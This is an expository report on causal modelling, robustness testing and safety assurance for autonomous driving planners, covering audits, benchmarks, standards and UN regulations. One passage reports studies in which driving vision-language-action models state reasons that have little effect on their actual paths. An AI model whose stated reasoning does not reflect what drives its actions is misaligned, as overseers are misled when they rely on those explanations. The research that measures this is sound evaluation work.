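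Well-placed deviations from expert play require much less data than fully random play. In noughts and crosses, Ghosh and colleagues counted how many games a dataset needs to contain 90 per cent of a set of test moves, each a single departure from expert play. Making every move at random took 49 times as many games as making one random move per game, at a random point. They advise against taking uniformly random actions on real machines without a separate safety layer.

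Raw LiDAR readings caused a different problem, because the search algorithm mistakes geometric relations between them for causal links. LiDAR measures distances with laser beams, and each agent in Navigation had twelve beams. One nearby agent shows up in several beams at once, so some readings follow almost exactly from others. Random actions cannot break these relations, because the geometry stays the same whatever the agents do. Removing the readings cut the error under adversarial behaviour by a factor of up to 157.

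Part of the reduction occurred because removing the LiDAR readings made the test easier. The models also had to predict those readings, which were the hardest quantities to predict. Random actions helped more without LiDAR. Models trained on pure expert data then had up to ten times the error of models trained at σ = 0.5, compared with two or three times when LiDAR was included.

### Deliberately wrong graphs

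An earlier model provides better evidence that the right graph matters. Zhang, Zhang and Li (2020), in *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks*, presented deep CAMA, which classifies an example by modelling how its features arise. Let Y be the class to predict, A its causes, X its effects, and C the other observed causes of those effects. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | a, x, c) ∝ p(y | a) · p(x | y, c)

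Suppose Y is how hard a driver brakes, X is the brightness of the brake lamp in a camera image, and C is the daylight, which also brightens the image. A change in daylight alters X, but p(x | y, c) stays valid, so the model can allow for the daylight when it infers the braking. Another hidden variable represents disturbances absent from training, and the model can use unlabelled test data to adjust the part of its network that handles them.

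On synthetic data, deep CAMA withstood shifts in X and C much better than an ordinary network, even without this adjustment. The comparison cannot show whether the graph caused the gain, because the networks also differed in size. The layer sizes listed by Zhang and colleagues imply about 3,100 parameters for the ordinary network and more than three million for deep CAMA. They tried a larger baseline on images of handwritten digits, where it was no more robust, but did not report one for the synthetic data.

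Their tests with wrong graphs are more informative, because the method and the data stay the same and the networks barely change. In one, they treated some effects of Y as other causes of X. In another, they swapped effects of Y with other causes of X. With one pair swapped, deep CAMA was about as robust as with the correct graph. Its robustness fell as they swapped more pairs, but it still beat the ordinary network when the mistakes were minor. The decline shows that deep CAMA's performance depended on having roughly the right graph and not just on the model's size. How much of its lead over the ordinary network came from the graph is unknown, because there was no baseline of equal size.

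### Structure or training objective?

The video model InfluenceField has a more complete set of controls. Yang and colleagues inserted their grid of locations and learned influences into an existing vision-language model and tested it on 793 questions about the causes and consequences of events in videos. They added two causal training objectives, which require the internal state to stay the same when colours or backgrounds change, and the state predicted after an intervention, such as removing an object, to match a simulator's output.

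The table shows accuracy, the average drop in accuracy on four altered question sets, and consistency. Consistency is the share of question pairs in which the answers about the real and imagined events agree or differ as they should.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Loss on altered sets (points) | Consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.3 | 7.3 | 66.8 |
| With an ordinary block of equal size | 59.1 | 7.2 | 68.0 |
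| InfluenceField without causal objectives | 62.9 | 7.3 | 69.5 |
| InfluenceField with shuffled intervention results | 64.0 | 7.2 | 70.4 |
| Full InfluenceField | 67.4 | 5.9 | 78.6 |

An ordinary block of equal size produced 4.8 of the 13.1 points gained in accuracy. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would have credited those points to causal structure. The model in the third row was trained on the same altered images as the full model, but as ordinary training examples. Its accuracy improved, but it dropped as much on the altered questions as the original model's did.

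Robustness therefore improved only with the causal objectives. Shuffling the intervention results removed nearly all of the improvement, so the content of those results mattered. This fits the InfluenceField theorem, in which interventions identify the graph. It also agrees with the study of random actions, where information about what actions do helped more than a mask did.

Yang and colleagues did not report results for an ordinary block trained with the same causal objectives. That comparison would show whether the objectives work as well without InfluenceField's architecture.

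One experiment tested whether the trained model uses the directions it has learned by reversing every influence at test time. Accuracy fell by 11.1 points on planning questions but by only 1.8 on descriptive ones, so the model evidently relies on direction to work out consequences. However, damaging any part that a network has learned to use usually lowers its accuracy, so this result does not show that a network trained without directions would have done worse.

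### Do causal inputs carry over better to new places?

Choosing only causal inputs is a simpler structural prior than a full graph. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested it on real data in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, comparing predictors on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as regions, so they could train a model in some and test it in others. They used existing knowledge of each subject to pick the inputs that influence the outcome.

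In every task, the predictor that used all the inputs was more accurate than the one that used only the causal inputs, in both the training domains and the new ones. The causal predictors also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to a new domain. Training methods designed for causal robustness did no better than standard methods given the same causal inputs.

These results count against the common argument that a model using causal inputs will be more accurate in a new city or hospital. They do not contradict the minimax theorems, which concern the worst case over strong disturbances. Differences between regions may rarely make a useful non-causal input as unreliable as a stuck lamp does. As in Zuo and Wang's explanation, some of the non-causal inputs may also stand in for true causes missing from the data.

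Whether this result applies to a vehicle depends on how the model is used. A model that forecasts other drivers' paths resembles the predictors in these 16 tasks, and extra inputs may well help it in a new city. The network that copies the brake lamp differs because its own driving breaks the correlation as soon as it takes control. A planner also has to predict the effects of actions it may never take, which none of the 16 tasks measured.

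### Can a network learn the causal model by itself?

Causal knowledge may still be necessary even though the graph-free network succeeded. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions under a sufficiently wide range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. "Learned" here means that someone who observes the agent's choices under all those shifts could work out the causal graph and its probabilities from the choices alone. The recovered model is exact for almost all environments of the type studied if the choices are optimal. When they are slightly worse than optimal, the model is approximate and becomes more accurate as the choices improve.

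An invented example gives the idea of the proof. Suppose braking costs 1, and failing to brake when a pedestrian steps out costs 10. A good agent brakes when the probability of a pedestrian is above 0.1. To find the probability r that a pedestrian steps out if someone makes it rain, an observer puts the agent in a mixture of two worlds. With probability q it rains, and otherwise someone keeps all pedestrians off the road. The agent knows q but not which world it is in, so it should start braking when

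10 · q · r > 1

If the agent switches at q = 0.25, then r = 0.4, so the observer has learned the effect of an intervention without looking inside the agent. If the agent's choices may be up to 0.1 worse than the best ones, the observer can conclude from the same switch only that r is between 0.36 and 0.44.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The shifts must include interventions on every variable in the environment that matters to the result, along with mixtures of those interventions, and the agent must be told which shift applies. The agent's decision must not affect the variables the result depends on. In the example, this last condition holds if braking does not affect whether the pedestrian steps out. It fails for a car whose braking changes the gap to the next car, so the theorem does not directly cover most closed-loop driving.

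The proof does not depend on how the agent works inside. The agent could be a network with an explicit graph, a network without one, or a very large table of decisions. If it chooses well under all the required shifts, its choices contain the causal information. An engineer therefore does not have to build in the causal model, and a graph with a missing arrow could prevent the agent from learning the right one. However, the theorem does not guarantee that ordinary training will produce such an agent. One network was trained only on legal games of noughts and crosses, which did not require it to learn the separate effect of the player. For that network, the mask was a practical substitute for data that did not exist.

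The requirement is also weaker when the range of shifts is narrower. To stay reliable when a dashboard lamp breaks, for example, a network needs to ignore the lamp, but it doesn't need to learn what makes pedestrians cross the road.

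## How can one test whether a system depends on the right inputs?

To find out which inputs a finished system depends on, testers have to change the inputs and measure how the output changes. The design alone doesn't settle this, because a network can learn to ignore the brake lamp without a causal graph, and adding a graph doesn't guarantee that it will, since the network can still use the lamp through a route its designers overlooked.

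### Why driving scores do not show it

*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a planner can closely match the recorded paths in nuScenes with almost no information about the road. A small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and navigation command had an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for the larger version of VAD, which also used six cameras. About 74 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving, where continuing the present motion is usually right.

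They also disturbed VAD's inputs:

| Input to VAD | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0.37 | 0.33 | 45.5 |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Speed reading halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 45.5 |

Blank camera images stopped VAD from detecting anything but added only 9 centimetres to its path error. The errors imply that blank images shifted the plans by at most 0.83 metres on average, while halving the speed reading shifted them by at least 2.82 metres. VAD's plans therefore depended much more on the speed reading than on the cameras, which its good score in the first row does not show.

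Other scores can also mislead. Li and colleagues added a measure of how often a planned path crosses the edge of the road. An optional step in UniAD, another planner, lowered its collision rate from 0.62 to 0.51 per cent by steering around other road users, but raised its rate of road-edge crossings from 1.72 to 7.83 per cent. The new measure can mislead too. When VAD received a speed of zero, its crossing rate halved, because a car that stays still does not cross the road edge.

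Path error also fails to predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven planners and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score on Bench2Drive. The scores it lists give −0.14, but neither figure is distinguishable from zero with so few planners. NAVSIM's combined score, which rewards progress and penalises collisions and leaving the road, was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. Its collision component alone had a correlation of 0.45. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends reporting a test on recorded drives together with a closed-loop test in which other road users react. However, even a metric that predicted closed-loop success perfectly would not show which inputs a planner depends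 on.

### Removing one object at a time

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, test the inputs directly. Their audit works on a finished planner, without retraining it. In planners such as VAD and SparseDrive, it deletes the vector for one detected object, runs the planner again and measures how far the plan moves. Call this distance rᵢ for object i. Dividing by the largest such distance in the scene gives the object's influence:

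Iᵢ = rᵢ / maxⱼ rⱼ

High influence is not a fault in itself, because a pedestrian in the road should have it. The audit therefore also estimates whether the object could physically matter:

ρᵢ = cᵢ · max(πᵢ, τᵢ) · ωᵢ

Here cᵢ is the detector's confidence that the object exists, πᵢ is how far the object or its predicted motion overlaps the car's path, and ωᵢ is a weight for its class, which is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The urgency τᵢ rises towards 1 as the time to a collision gets shorter. The two estimates combine into a score for suspicious dependence:

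scoreᵢ = Iᵢ · (1 − ρᵢ) · (1 + λσᵢ)

The last factor raises the score of objects whose influence varies between environments, such as sun and rain. It needs repeated measurements of the same object, so it is omitted when the audit has only single frames. The audit flags objects that score above 0.5. If ρᵢ is 0.6 or more, it sets the score to zero so that it never flags an object rated as physically relevant.

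The average values from Guo and colleagues' synthetic test scenes show how this works:

| Object | Influence I | Plausibility ρ | I · (1 − ρ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 | Flagged |
| Pedestrian | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.13 | Protected, score set to 0 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 | Below the threshold |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Below the threshold |

Distinguishing the mailbox from the other objects takes both influence and the physical estimate, because its influence is similar to the pedestrian's and, like the tree, it is beside the road. The billboard's average influence is misleading because the planner brakes for billboards only in sunshine, which makes up a third of these scenes. Its influence in the sunny scenes must be around 0.75, which is enough for a flag.

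Because each distance is divided by the largest one, the most influential object always has an influence of 1, even on an empty road where deleting it moves the plan by only a centimetre. A mailbox would score 0.94 if it were the most influential object. Anyone using the audit should therefore also look at the raw distance rᵢ.

### What the audit found

Guo and colleagues used 400 synthetic scenes and a hand-written planner with two deliberate faults, braking for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards in sunshine. They therefore knew which objects an audit should flag. They compared their score with three simpler rules. Precision is the share of a method's flags that are correct, recall is the share of the objects it should flag that it does flag, and F1 combines the two.

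| Rule for flagging | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Low physical plausibility | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Influence that varies between environments | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| CADET's score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The first rule flags real hazards, and the second flags hundreds of trees that the planner already ignores. The third looks for relations that change between environments, as invariant causal prediction does, so it misses braking for mailboxes, which is equally common in every environment. It also flags pedestrians, because the planner is rightly more careful around them at night.

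The score is well suited to these scenes because both faults involve objects away from the car's path, where the physical estimate is reliable. The audit would probably miss a planner that braked for a harmless object in its own lane.

Guo and colleagues then audited SparseDrive on 81 real frames from nuScenes. Deleting a physically relevant object changed the plan by 4.6 per cent on average, compared with 0.5 per cent for an irrelevant one. The ratio is about 9.5 before rounding, so the planner mostly depends on the right objects. But deleting the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the plan by 4.8 per cent on average, about as much as deleting an average relevant object.

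That comparison is between a maximum and an average. The counts imply roughly 40 irrelevant objects per frame, and the largest of 40 values can be high even when nearly all are tiny. The finding still matters for safety, because a single wrong cue can cause unnecessary braking. It is weaker evidence that SparseDrive has learned specific false associations, which would require the same kind of object to have high influence in frame after frame.

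The audit can also be used as a repair, by deleting the objects it flags while the planner is running. On SparseDrive, this raised a stability index from 0.887 to 0.896 and increased path error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues treat the increase in path error as negligible and take it as proof that path error cannot reveal a change in causal dependence. But the increase of 7 centimetres is larger than the 5-centimetre improvement that CausalVAD's modules made to the same planner, and the stability index changed by only about 1 per cent. Li and colleagues' test with blank cameras is much better evidence for the same conclusion.

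### A test that passes by construction

The stability index measures how little the plan moves when irrelevant objects disappear:

stability = 1 − average distance between the plans with and without them

To compute stability, a tester has to choose which objects count as irrelevant. Guo and colleagues found that the obvious choice, objects with a low ρ, makes the test circular. Suppose the repair deletes every object with ρ below 0.2, and the test then applies the same rule and checks whether the plan changes. The test has nothing left to delete, so the stability is exactly 1, and would be even if the formula for ρ were nonsense.

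They built two replacement tests. One deletes stationary objects that the scene generator placed well clear of the road, without using ρ to select them. The other adds an irrelevant object to the scene and compares the plans that the complete system, including the repair, produces with and without that object.

| Repair | Circular test | Deletion by known status | Added object |
|---|---|---|---|
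| None | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| Delete everything with low ρ | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Delete what CADET flags | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.969 |

The circular test exaggerated CADET's result only slightly here, but the gap grew to 0.064 with a planner that depended more on mailboxes. Real frames have no labels showing which objects are irrelevant, so the SparseDrive figures of 0.887 and 0.896 could only be measured with the circular test. Guo and colleagues describe the improvement as an upper bound.

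The replacements are less independent of the rule than they look. The added object always stands clear of the car's path, so its ρ is close to zero and the crude repair in the second row deletes it. The repair and the test no longer use the same formula, but both are still based on the assumption that objects beside the road don't matter. A fully independent test would need labels from people who judged the scenes without that rule, like the human labels in *Causal Agents*.

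### Stability and response together

A planner that ignored every object would have perfect stability. Guo and colleagues therefore also measure response, by changing a relevant object, for example making the car in front brake, and counting how often the plan changes in the right direction. These are the results for their standard synthetic planner, with stability measured by adding an object:

| Objects deleted | Stability | Response | Share of objects deleted |
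|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.69 | – |
| A random selection | 0.88 | 0.63 | 13% |
| Those with high influence | 0.97 | 0.17 | 38% |
| Those with low ρ | 0.99 | 0.69 | 67% |
| Those CADET flags | 0.97 | 0.69 | 13% |

Deleting the most influential objects also removes the hazards, so the planner reacts correctly to just one change in six, as the response column shows. A test of stability alone would miss this, because deleting these objects scores as well on stability as deleting the ones CADET flags.

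The response measure has two weaknesses. It counts only the direction of the change, so a plan that slows only slightly when the car ahead brakes hard counts as a success. It also tests only hazards with a high ρ, which CADET never deletes, and this brings back some of the circularity that Guo and colleagues removed from the stability test. A stricter test would include hazards that the formula underrates and compare the size of each response with the braking the situation requires.

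### What the physical rule can miss

The formula for ρ multiplies everything by the detector's confidence. Suppose a pedestrian is in the car's path in heavy rain, but the detector is only 30 per cent confident. With a class weight of 1, ρ is 0.3. If the planner is correctly braking for this person, the influence is 1 and the score is 0.7, so the audit flags the pedestrian and the repair deletes them. A class weight of 1.5 would only lower the score to 0.55. Low confidence should make the system less certain about the object, but it is not evidence that the object is harmless.

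If the detector misses a pedestrian, there is no vector to delete, so the audit cannot reveal that the planner has failed to respond. A red light stands beside or above the road and will never collide with anything, so a rule based on paths and collision times would classify it as irrelevant. SparseDrive's audit covered only detected road users, which avoids this mistake but leaves the planner's use of signals untested. The audit also leaves out the car's own speed, which Li and colleagues found to dominate VAD's plans.

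A careful driver slows beside a parked van because it may hide a child who could run into the road. The van's ρ is near zero because it is stationary and outside the car's path, so a planner that had learned to slow beside it would appear to depend on a spurious cue.

Deleting one object at a time can also miss cues that several objects share. If a planner brakes whenever it detects at least one mailbox and the scene contains two, deleting either one changes nothing, so both appear to have no influence. Guo and colleagues plan to extend the audit to sets of objects because a planner may also depend slightly on each of many objects.

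*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer classification that handles several of these cases. An object is active if removing it over the past two seconds would change the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect now but could have one within half a second, like a pedestrian at the kerb. Everything else is a distractor. A green light counts as active because it is why the car is moving. The half-second limit is short, though. A car travelling at 10 metres per second takes two seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, but on a strict reading a child one second from the road would be a distractor.

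These labels take a lot of work to produce. Chembu and colleagues used a large language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to draw a causal graph for each scene. People then checked every graph and corrected 46 per cent of them. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's status, most often from cause to distractor. The final benchmark has 7,285 questions, and a check of 365 of them found an error rate of 0.8 per cent.

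The benchmark also tests path planning when the question describes one change to the scene, such as the light turning red, but the images still show the original scene. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest error of 13 models on the unchanged scenes, 0.68 metres, but its error was 2.90 metres when the question described a change. This test measures something different from CADET's audit because the change is only in the question, so a model that does badly on it might still stop at a real red light.

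### Editing the images

Deleting an object's vector may leave traces of the object elsewhere in the network, such as in the features of the surrounding road. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, instead erased objects from the camera images, along with their shadows and reflections. They tested planners that write a reason for each manoeuvre before producing a path, and erased the object named in that reason. Five people rated the edited images 4.6 out of 5 on average for realism and completeness, and the team discarded scenes where a trace remained, such as the glow of a tail light.

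In all the edited scenes, the models stopped citing the missing object, but their new paths did not always match their new reasons. In one case, a model's stated manoeuvre changed from moving right around a stopped truck to moving left, while its path stayed about the same.

To check whether the written reason affects the path, Manalu and colleagues kept the images fixed and edited the text. For comparison, they blanked the cameras, which moved the path 2.4 to 3.3 metres on average, so these models clearly use their cameras. Rewriting the stated decision had the largest effect on Alpamayo-1.5, but even there it moved the path only 19 per cent as far as blanking the cameras did, after allowing for the effect of rewording alone.

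A driving model's stated reason can agree with its path while having little effect on it, as AutoVLA's results show. On scenes from nuScenes, AutoVLA's path went to the side given in its stated decision in 187 of 202 cases. Yet replacing that decision with one from another scene moved the path only about a centimetre more than paraphrasing it did. The reason and the path appear to agree because the scene is a common cause of both. Alpamayo-1.5's path went to the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases, no better than chance. Part of that may be due to the measure, which is based on where the path ends, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right still counts as going right.

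### Auditing the causes of bad images

The tests so far identify which objects matter. Drivers also need to know which imaging conditions a vision system can tolerate, and these conditions usually occur together. In poor light, a camera may use a longer exposure, which blurs moving objects, and a higher ISO setting, which adds noise.

Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2026), separate these effects with a causal graph of the camera. For an imaging factor V and a performance measure M, such as accuracy, they estimate

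effect = E[M | do(V = new value)] − E[M | do(V = old value)]

The graph determines which other factors to adjust for. A statistical model then predicts M from V and those factors, and the audit averages the difference between the model's predictions at the two values of V.

Light is a confounder here, as the type of road was in the car-following example. Cameras use high ISO mostly in the dark, so without adjusting for light, an engineer might work on reducing noise when the main problem is darkness.

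Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on three image classifiers under ten simulated imaging conditions, each with five interacting kinds of image damage. They measured the true effects by intervening in the simulation, and the method's estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average. The effect of one kind of damage alone poorly predicted its effect in combination with others. One kind of noise lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 by 29 points on its own, but by only 7 and 12 points in two of the mixed conditions, probably because the other damage had already caused many of the same mistakes.

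The audit also tolerated errors in the graph. Omitting up to four arrows increased the average error by about 0.4 points, while adding up to four increased it by no more than 0.04. As in the example with the pedestrian and the cyclist, a missing arrow does more harm than an unnecessary one. Individual estimates varied more than the averages show, with a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.3 points when arrows were omitted.

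All of these images were simulated, because public collections rarely keep the camera settings. A company that records exposure, ISO and lighting for its own fleet could run the audit on real images, as long as it records every important factor. The audit would cover the vision system but not the driving decisions based on it.

### Searching for failures

A complementary approach looks for situations in which the complete system fails and then asks what caused the failure. Giamattei, Guerriero and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-driven Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, present CART, which uses a causal model to choose simulated tests. Sixteen variables describe each test, including road type, weather, target speed and the presence of other vehicles. Six safety requirements cover matters such as collisions and staying in the lane. CART repeats four steps:

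1. Learn a causal graph and its equations from the tests run so far.
2. Take one of the most dangerous tests and choose a variable to change.
3. Use the model to predict the outcome for every possible value of that variable.
4. Run only the most dangerous prediction in the simulator, and add the result to the data.

The prediction step saves time because a simulated test is slow. The study's 4,457 tests took 676 computing hours, or about nine minutes each.

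Giamattei and colleagues tested Pylot, a driving system, in CARLA. Starting from 100 earlier tests, CART found an average of 13.65 violations in a two-hour session. SAMOTA, the strongest competing method, found 8.80 from the same number of starting tests and 9.45 from its usual 39. With 39 starting tests, CART found 10.95, which was not significantly better than SAMOTA. The 100 starting tests would take about 15 hours to run, so CART's advantage is clearest for teams that already have the data.

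Nearly all the violations CART found concerned two requirements, keeping a distance from other vehicles and reaching the destination in time. When the aim was instead to violate as many different requirements as possible, CART with 100 starting tests typically found violations of three of the six requirements, and the other methods found violations of two. No method found a violation involving a pedestrian. That could mean Pylot is safe around pedestrians or that the sixteen variables cannot describe a difficult encounter with one.

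It is also unclear how much the causal model contributed. CART's predictions had an error of 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for SAMOTA's ordinary statistical models. But SAMOTA ranked the tests slightly better, and the choice of the next test depends on ranking. The two methods also search differently. The 100 starting tests used randomly chosen inputs, which removes most confounding before the causal analysis begins. The right control would have been an ordinary regression inside CART's search procedure.

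Failed tests can suggest which inputs to check, whichever method finds them. In one set of ten tests that violated the distance requirement, nine had a motorcycle or bicycle nearby. Giamattei and colleagues suggest that the obstacle detector may be poor at recognising two-wheelers. Rerunning those nine tests with only the two-wheelers removed would show whether the two-wheelers caused the violations.

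## What evidence is needed before relying on such a model in a safety-critical system?

To justify relying on a system that could injure people, engineers usually write a safety case, which consists of a claim about safety, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The claim applies only within a stated operating domain, the conditions for which the system is intended. For example, a company might claim that on dry city streets in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, its car avoids every pedestrian collision that a careful driver would avoid. The evidence might be the results from ten thousand staged crossings. For the argument, the company would have to explain why those crossings represent the ones the car will meet in traffic.

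A causal graph is usually part of the argument that connects test results to a safety claim. Suppose a company tested braking at 30 and 50 km/h and argues that the results also cover 40 km/h, because stopping distance depends only on speed, pedal pressure and the road surface. This assumes the graph has no arrow from brake temperature to stopping distance. If the brakes heat up and weaken on a long descent, the test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim about 40 km/h.

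### What the standards require

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A planner that uses the car's own brake lamp to decide when to brake is such a hazard, since the camera, the network and the brakes all work as designed. The standard requires manufacturers to look for the conditions that trigger these failures and to argue that any conditions they have not found are rare enough. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a publicly available specification with a lower status than a full ISO standard, takes a similar approach to AI components, covering their safety requirements, training data, testing and monitoring in use. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a complete safety case and lists the topics it must address, but sets no minimum test score.

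ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and the work areas around them. It requires functions that protect people, such as emergency stops and speed limits, to reach specified levels of reliability, which is hard to demonstrate for a neural network. A practical solution is to leave protection to simpler, separately tested equipment and let the learned planner move the robot only within the limits it enforces.

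In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that apply binding UN vehicle rules and recognise each other's approvals. The other version, listed as Global Technical Regulation 26 in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations, is a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into domestic law. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring vehicles after deployment. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the drafts required a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

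Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Countries have six months to object under a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), so it will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and only if no more than a fifth of them object. UN News expected it to take effect sooner, within about a month. Inside Global Tech noted that the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in May 2026. China's mandatory standard will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

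None of these documents treats a causal graph alone as proof of safety. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), describes the UN rules as technology neutral. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A manufacturer can therefore use a graph in its argument, but the assessor has to judge whether the evidence supports that argument.

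### Causal models in hazard analysis

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes using a structural causal model to describe the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model covers the environment, the context and the system's internal state. It combines fixed rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that software can check. Engineers would use it to trace how hazards arise and to derive safety requirements from them.

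An invented example shows what the causal links add. A car travelling at 15 m/s takes half a second to react, then brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road or 3 m/s² on a wet one. It therefore needs 30 metres to stop on the dry road and 45 metres on the wet one. Its cameras recognise pedestrians at 50 metres in clear weather and 35 metres in rain.

Varying one factor at a time misses a failure that occurs only when rain affects both the road and the cameras. On a wet road in clear weather, the car needs 45 metres to stop and recognises pedestrians at 50. On a dry road with the shorter camera range, it needs 30 metres and recognises them at 35. In rain, it needs 45 metres but recognises them only at 35. A graph with arrows from rain to both road condition and camera range shows that these changes occur together. In rain, the car must therefore either recognise pedestrians at 45 metres or stay below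 about 13 metres per second.

Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with driving examples of hazard analysis and of deriving requirements. They also present the model as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and monitoring a system in use, which are much harder tasks. The examples can show that engineers could apply the method. To test whether it makes vehicles safer, researchers would have to give the same vehicle to teams working with and without the method, then compare the hazards each team found with the failures that later testing revealed. *AV-SLAF*, a related method, produced 84 pairs of performance limitations and triggering conditions for autonomous port vehicles. The list is detailed, but it does not show how many hazards are missing.

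In *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) applies the distinction between prediction and intervention to safety assurance. For example, human drivers slow down in fog, so accident records may understate the danger of poor visibility to a car that does not slow down.

### The evidence in order

The following sequence is based on what a safety case needs and how causal models have failed in theory and experiments. No standard sets out this sequence.

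1. **Reasons for every arrow and every omission.** The wheeled robot's graph has eight arrows and seven omissions, so it needs fifteen reasons. Some hold only within limits. In the earlier example, omitting the arrow from turning rate to y caused an error of only 2.5 millimetres over a tenth of a second, but over a full second the error would be 24 centimetres. The reason for the omission must therefore state the longest permitted step.
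2. **Attempts to refute the graph with data.** A test of the independences that the missing arrows imply is useful only if it could have found a contradiction. With 1,000 independent records, a standard test at the 5 per cent level detects a correlation of 0.1 about nine times in ten, but a correlation of 0.03 only about one time in six.
3. **Interventions on the real system.** Engineers write down the model's prediction, change a command and measure the result. They should compare the size of the effect as well as its direction. A model that predicts twice the real effect of braking gets the direction right and still stops too late.
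4. **Faults in true causes as well as irrelevant inputs.** A test that disturbs only irrelevant inputs cannot show whether the system copes with a faulty speed reading. Audits of individual inputs can show whether the finished system really depends on the causes in its graph.
5. **Closed-loop tests.** The complete system, including its controller and fallback, has to operate among people and vehicles that react to it.
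6. **Field exposure.** Real roads and factories contain causes that nobody listed. Operation can begin in a small part of the intended domain and expand as evidence accumulates.
7. **A monitor and a fallback.** Every assumption that could fail in use needs a check and a safe response. The earlier steps show which assumptions need checking, but an initial monitor and fallback have to work before the first test near the public.

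A safety case does not always have to show that the graph caused the system's good performance, because the cause matters less when enough representative tests support the safety claim directly. Matched controls, which compare the system with an otherwise identical one without the graph, become important when the graph is used to extend the results to untested conditions.

### Experimenting safely

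Changing commands and injecting faults can injure people, but a simulator removes this danger. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* uses the MetaDrive simulator to check a model's predictions about actions that the car never took. For each recorded driving state, its benchmark records whether each of the paths and speeds that a planner could have chosen is safe over the next moments.

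A simulator is itself a causal model. If its programmers left out the effect of road spray on laser sensors, and the planner's graph omits the same effect, the planner will pass the simulated test but fail on a wet motorway. This is why UN rules require manufacturers to show that their simulators are credible. One way to do this is to repeat a sample of the simulated interventions on a test track, where dummies can stand in for pedestrians and the car can brake as hard as possible.

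A track cannot reproduce the variety of real traffic, so some questions require small experiments on the road. In the cut-in example, each extra 1 m/s² of braking adds 2 metres to the gap two seconds later. The car could check this by randomly braking 0.5 m/s² harder or softer than planned, but only when both choices leave plenty of room. The randomness removes confounding, as the coin toss did for the lead car.

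Such caution makes the experiment longer. Suppose the other driver's behaviour adds noise to the gap with a standard deviation of 3 metres. After adjusting for the initial gap and the planned braking, estimating the effect with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 900 trials if the braking changes are 0.5 m/s². Changes of 2 m/s² are four times as large and would need about 56 trials, a sixteenth as many. The results apply only to mild braking with a large gap, and extending them to emergency braking requires known physics or track tests.

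### How many miles without a death?

Fatal failures are so rare that road testing alone takes an enormous distance to rule them out. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of none in n miles is exp(−λn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the distance needed for 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ:

n = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and finds that about 275 million miles without a death are required. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

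"95 per cent confidence" here means that a car as dangerous as the average human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record, not that the car has a 95 per cent probability of being safer than that driver. Non-fatal injury crashes are much more common than fatal ones, so evidence about them accumulates faster. But they predict deaths well only if the same failures cause both. A car that often bumps into parked vehicles at low speed may have a different fault from one that occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at night.

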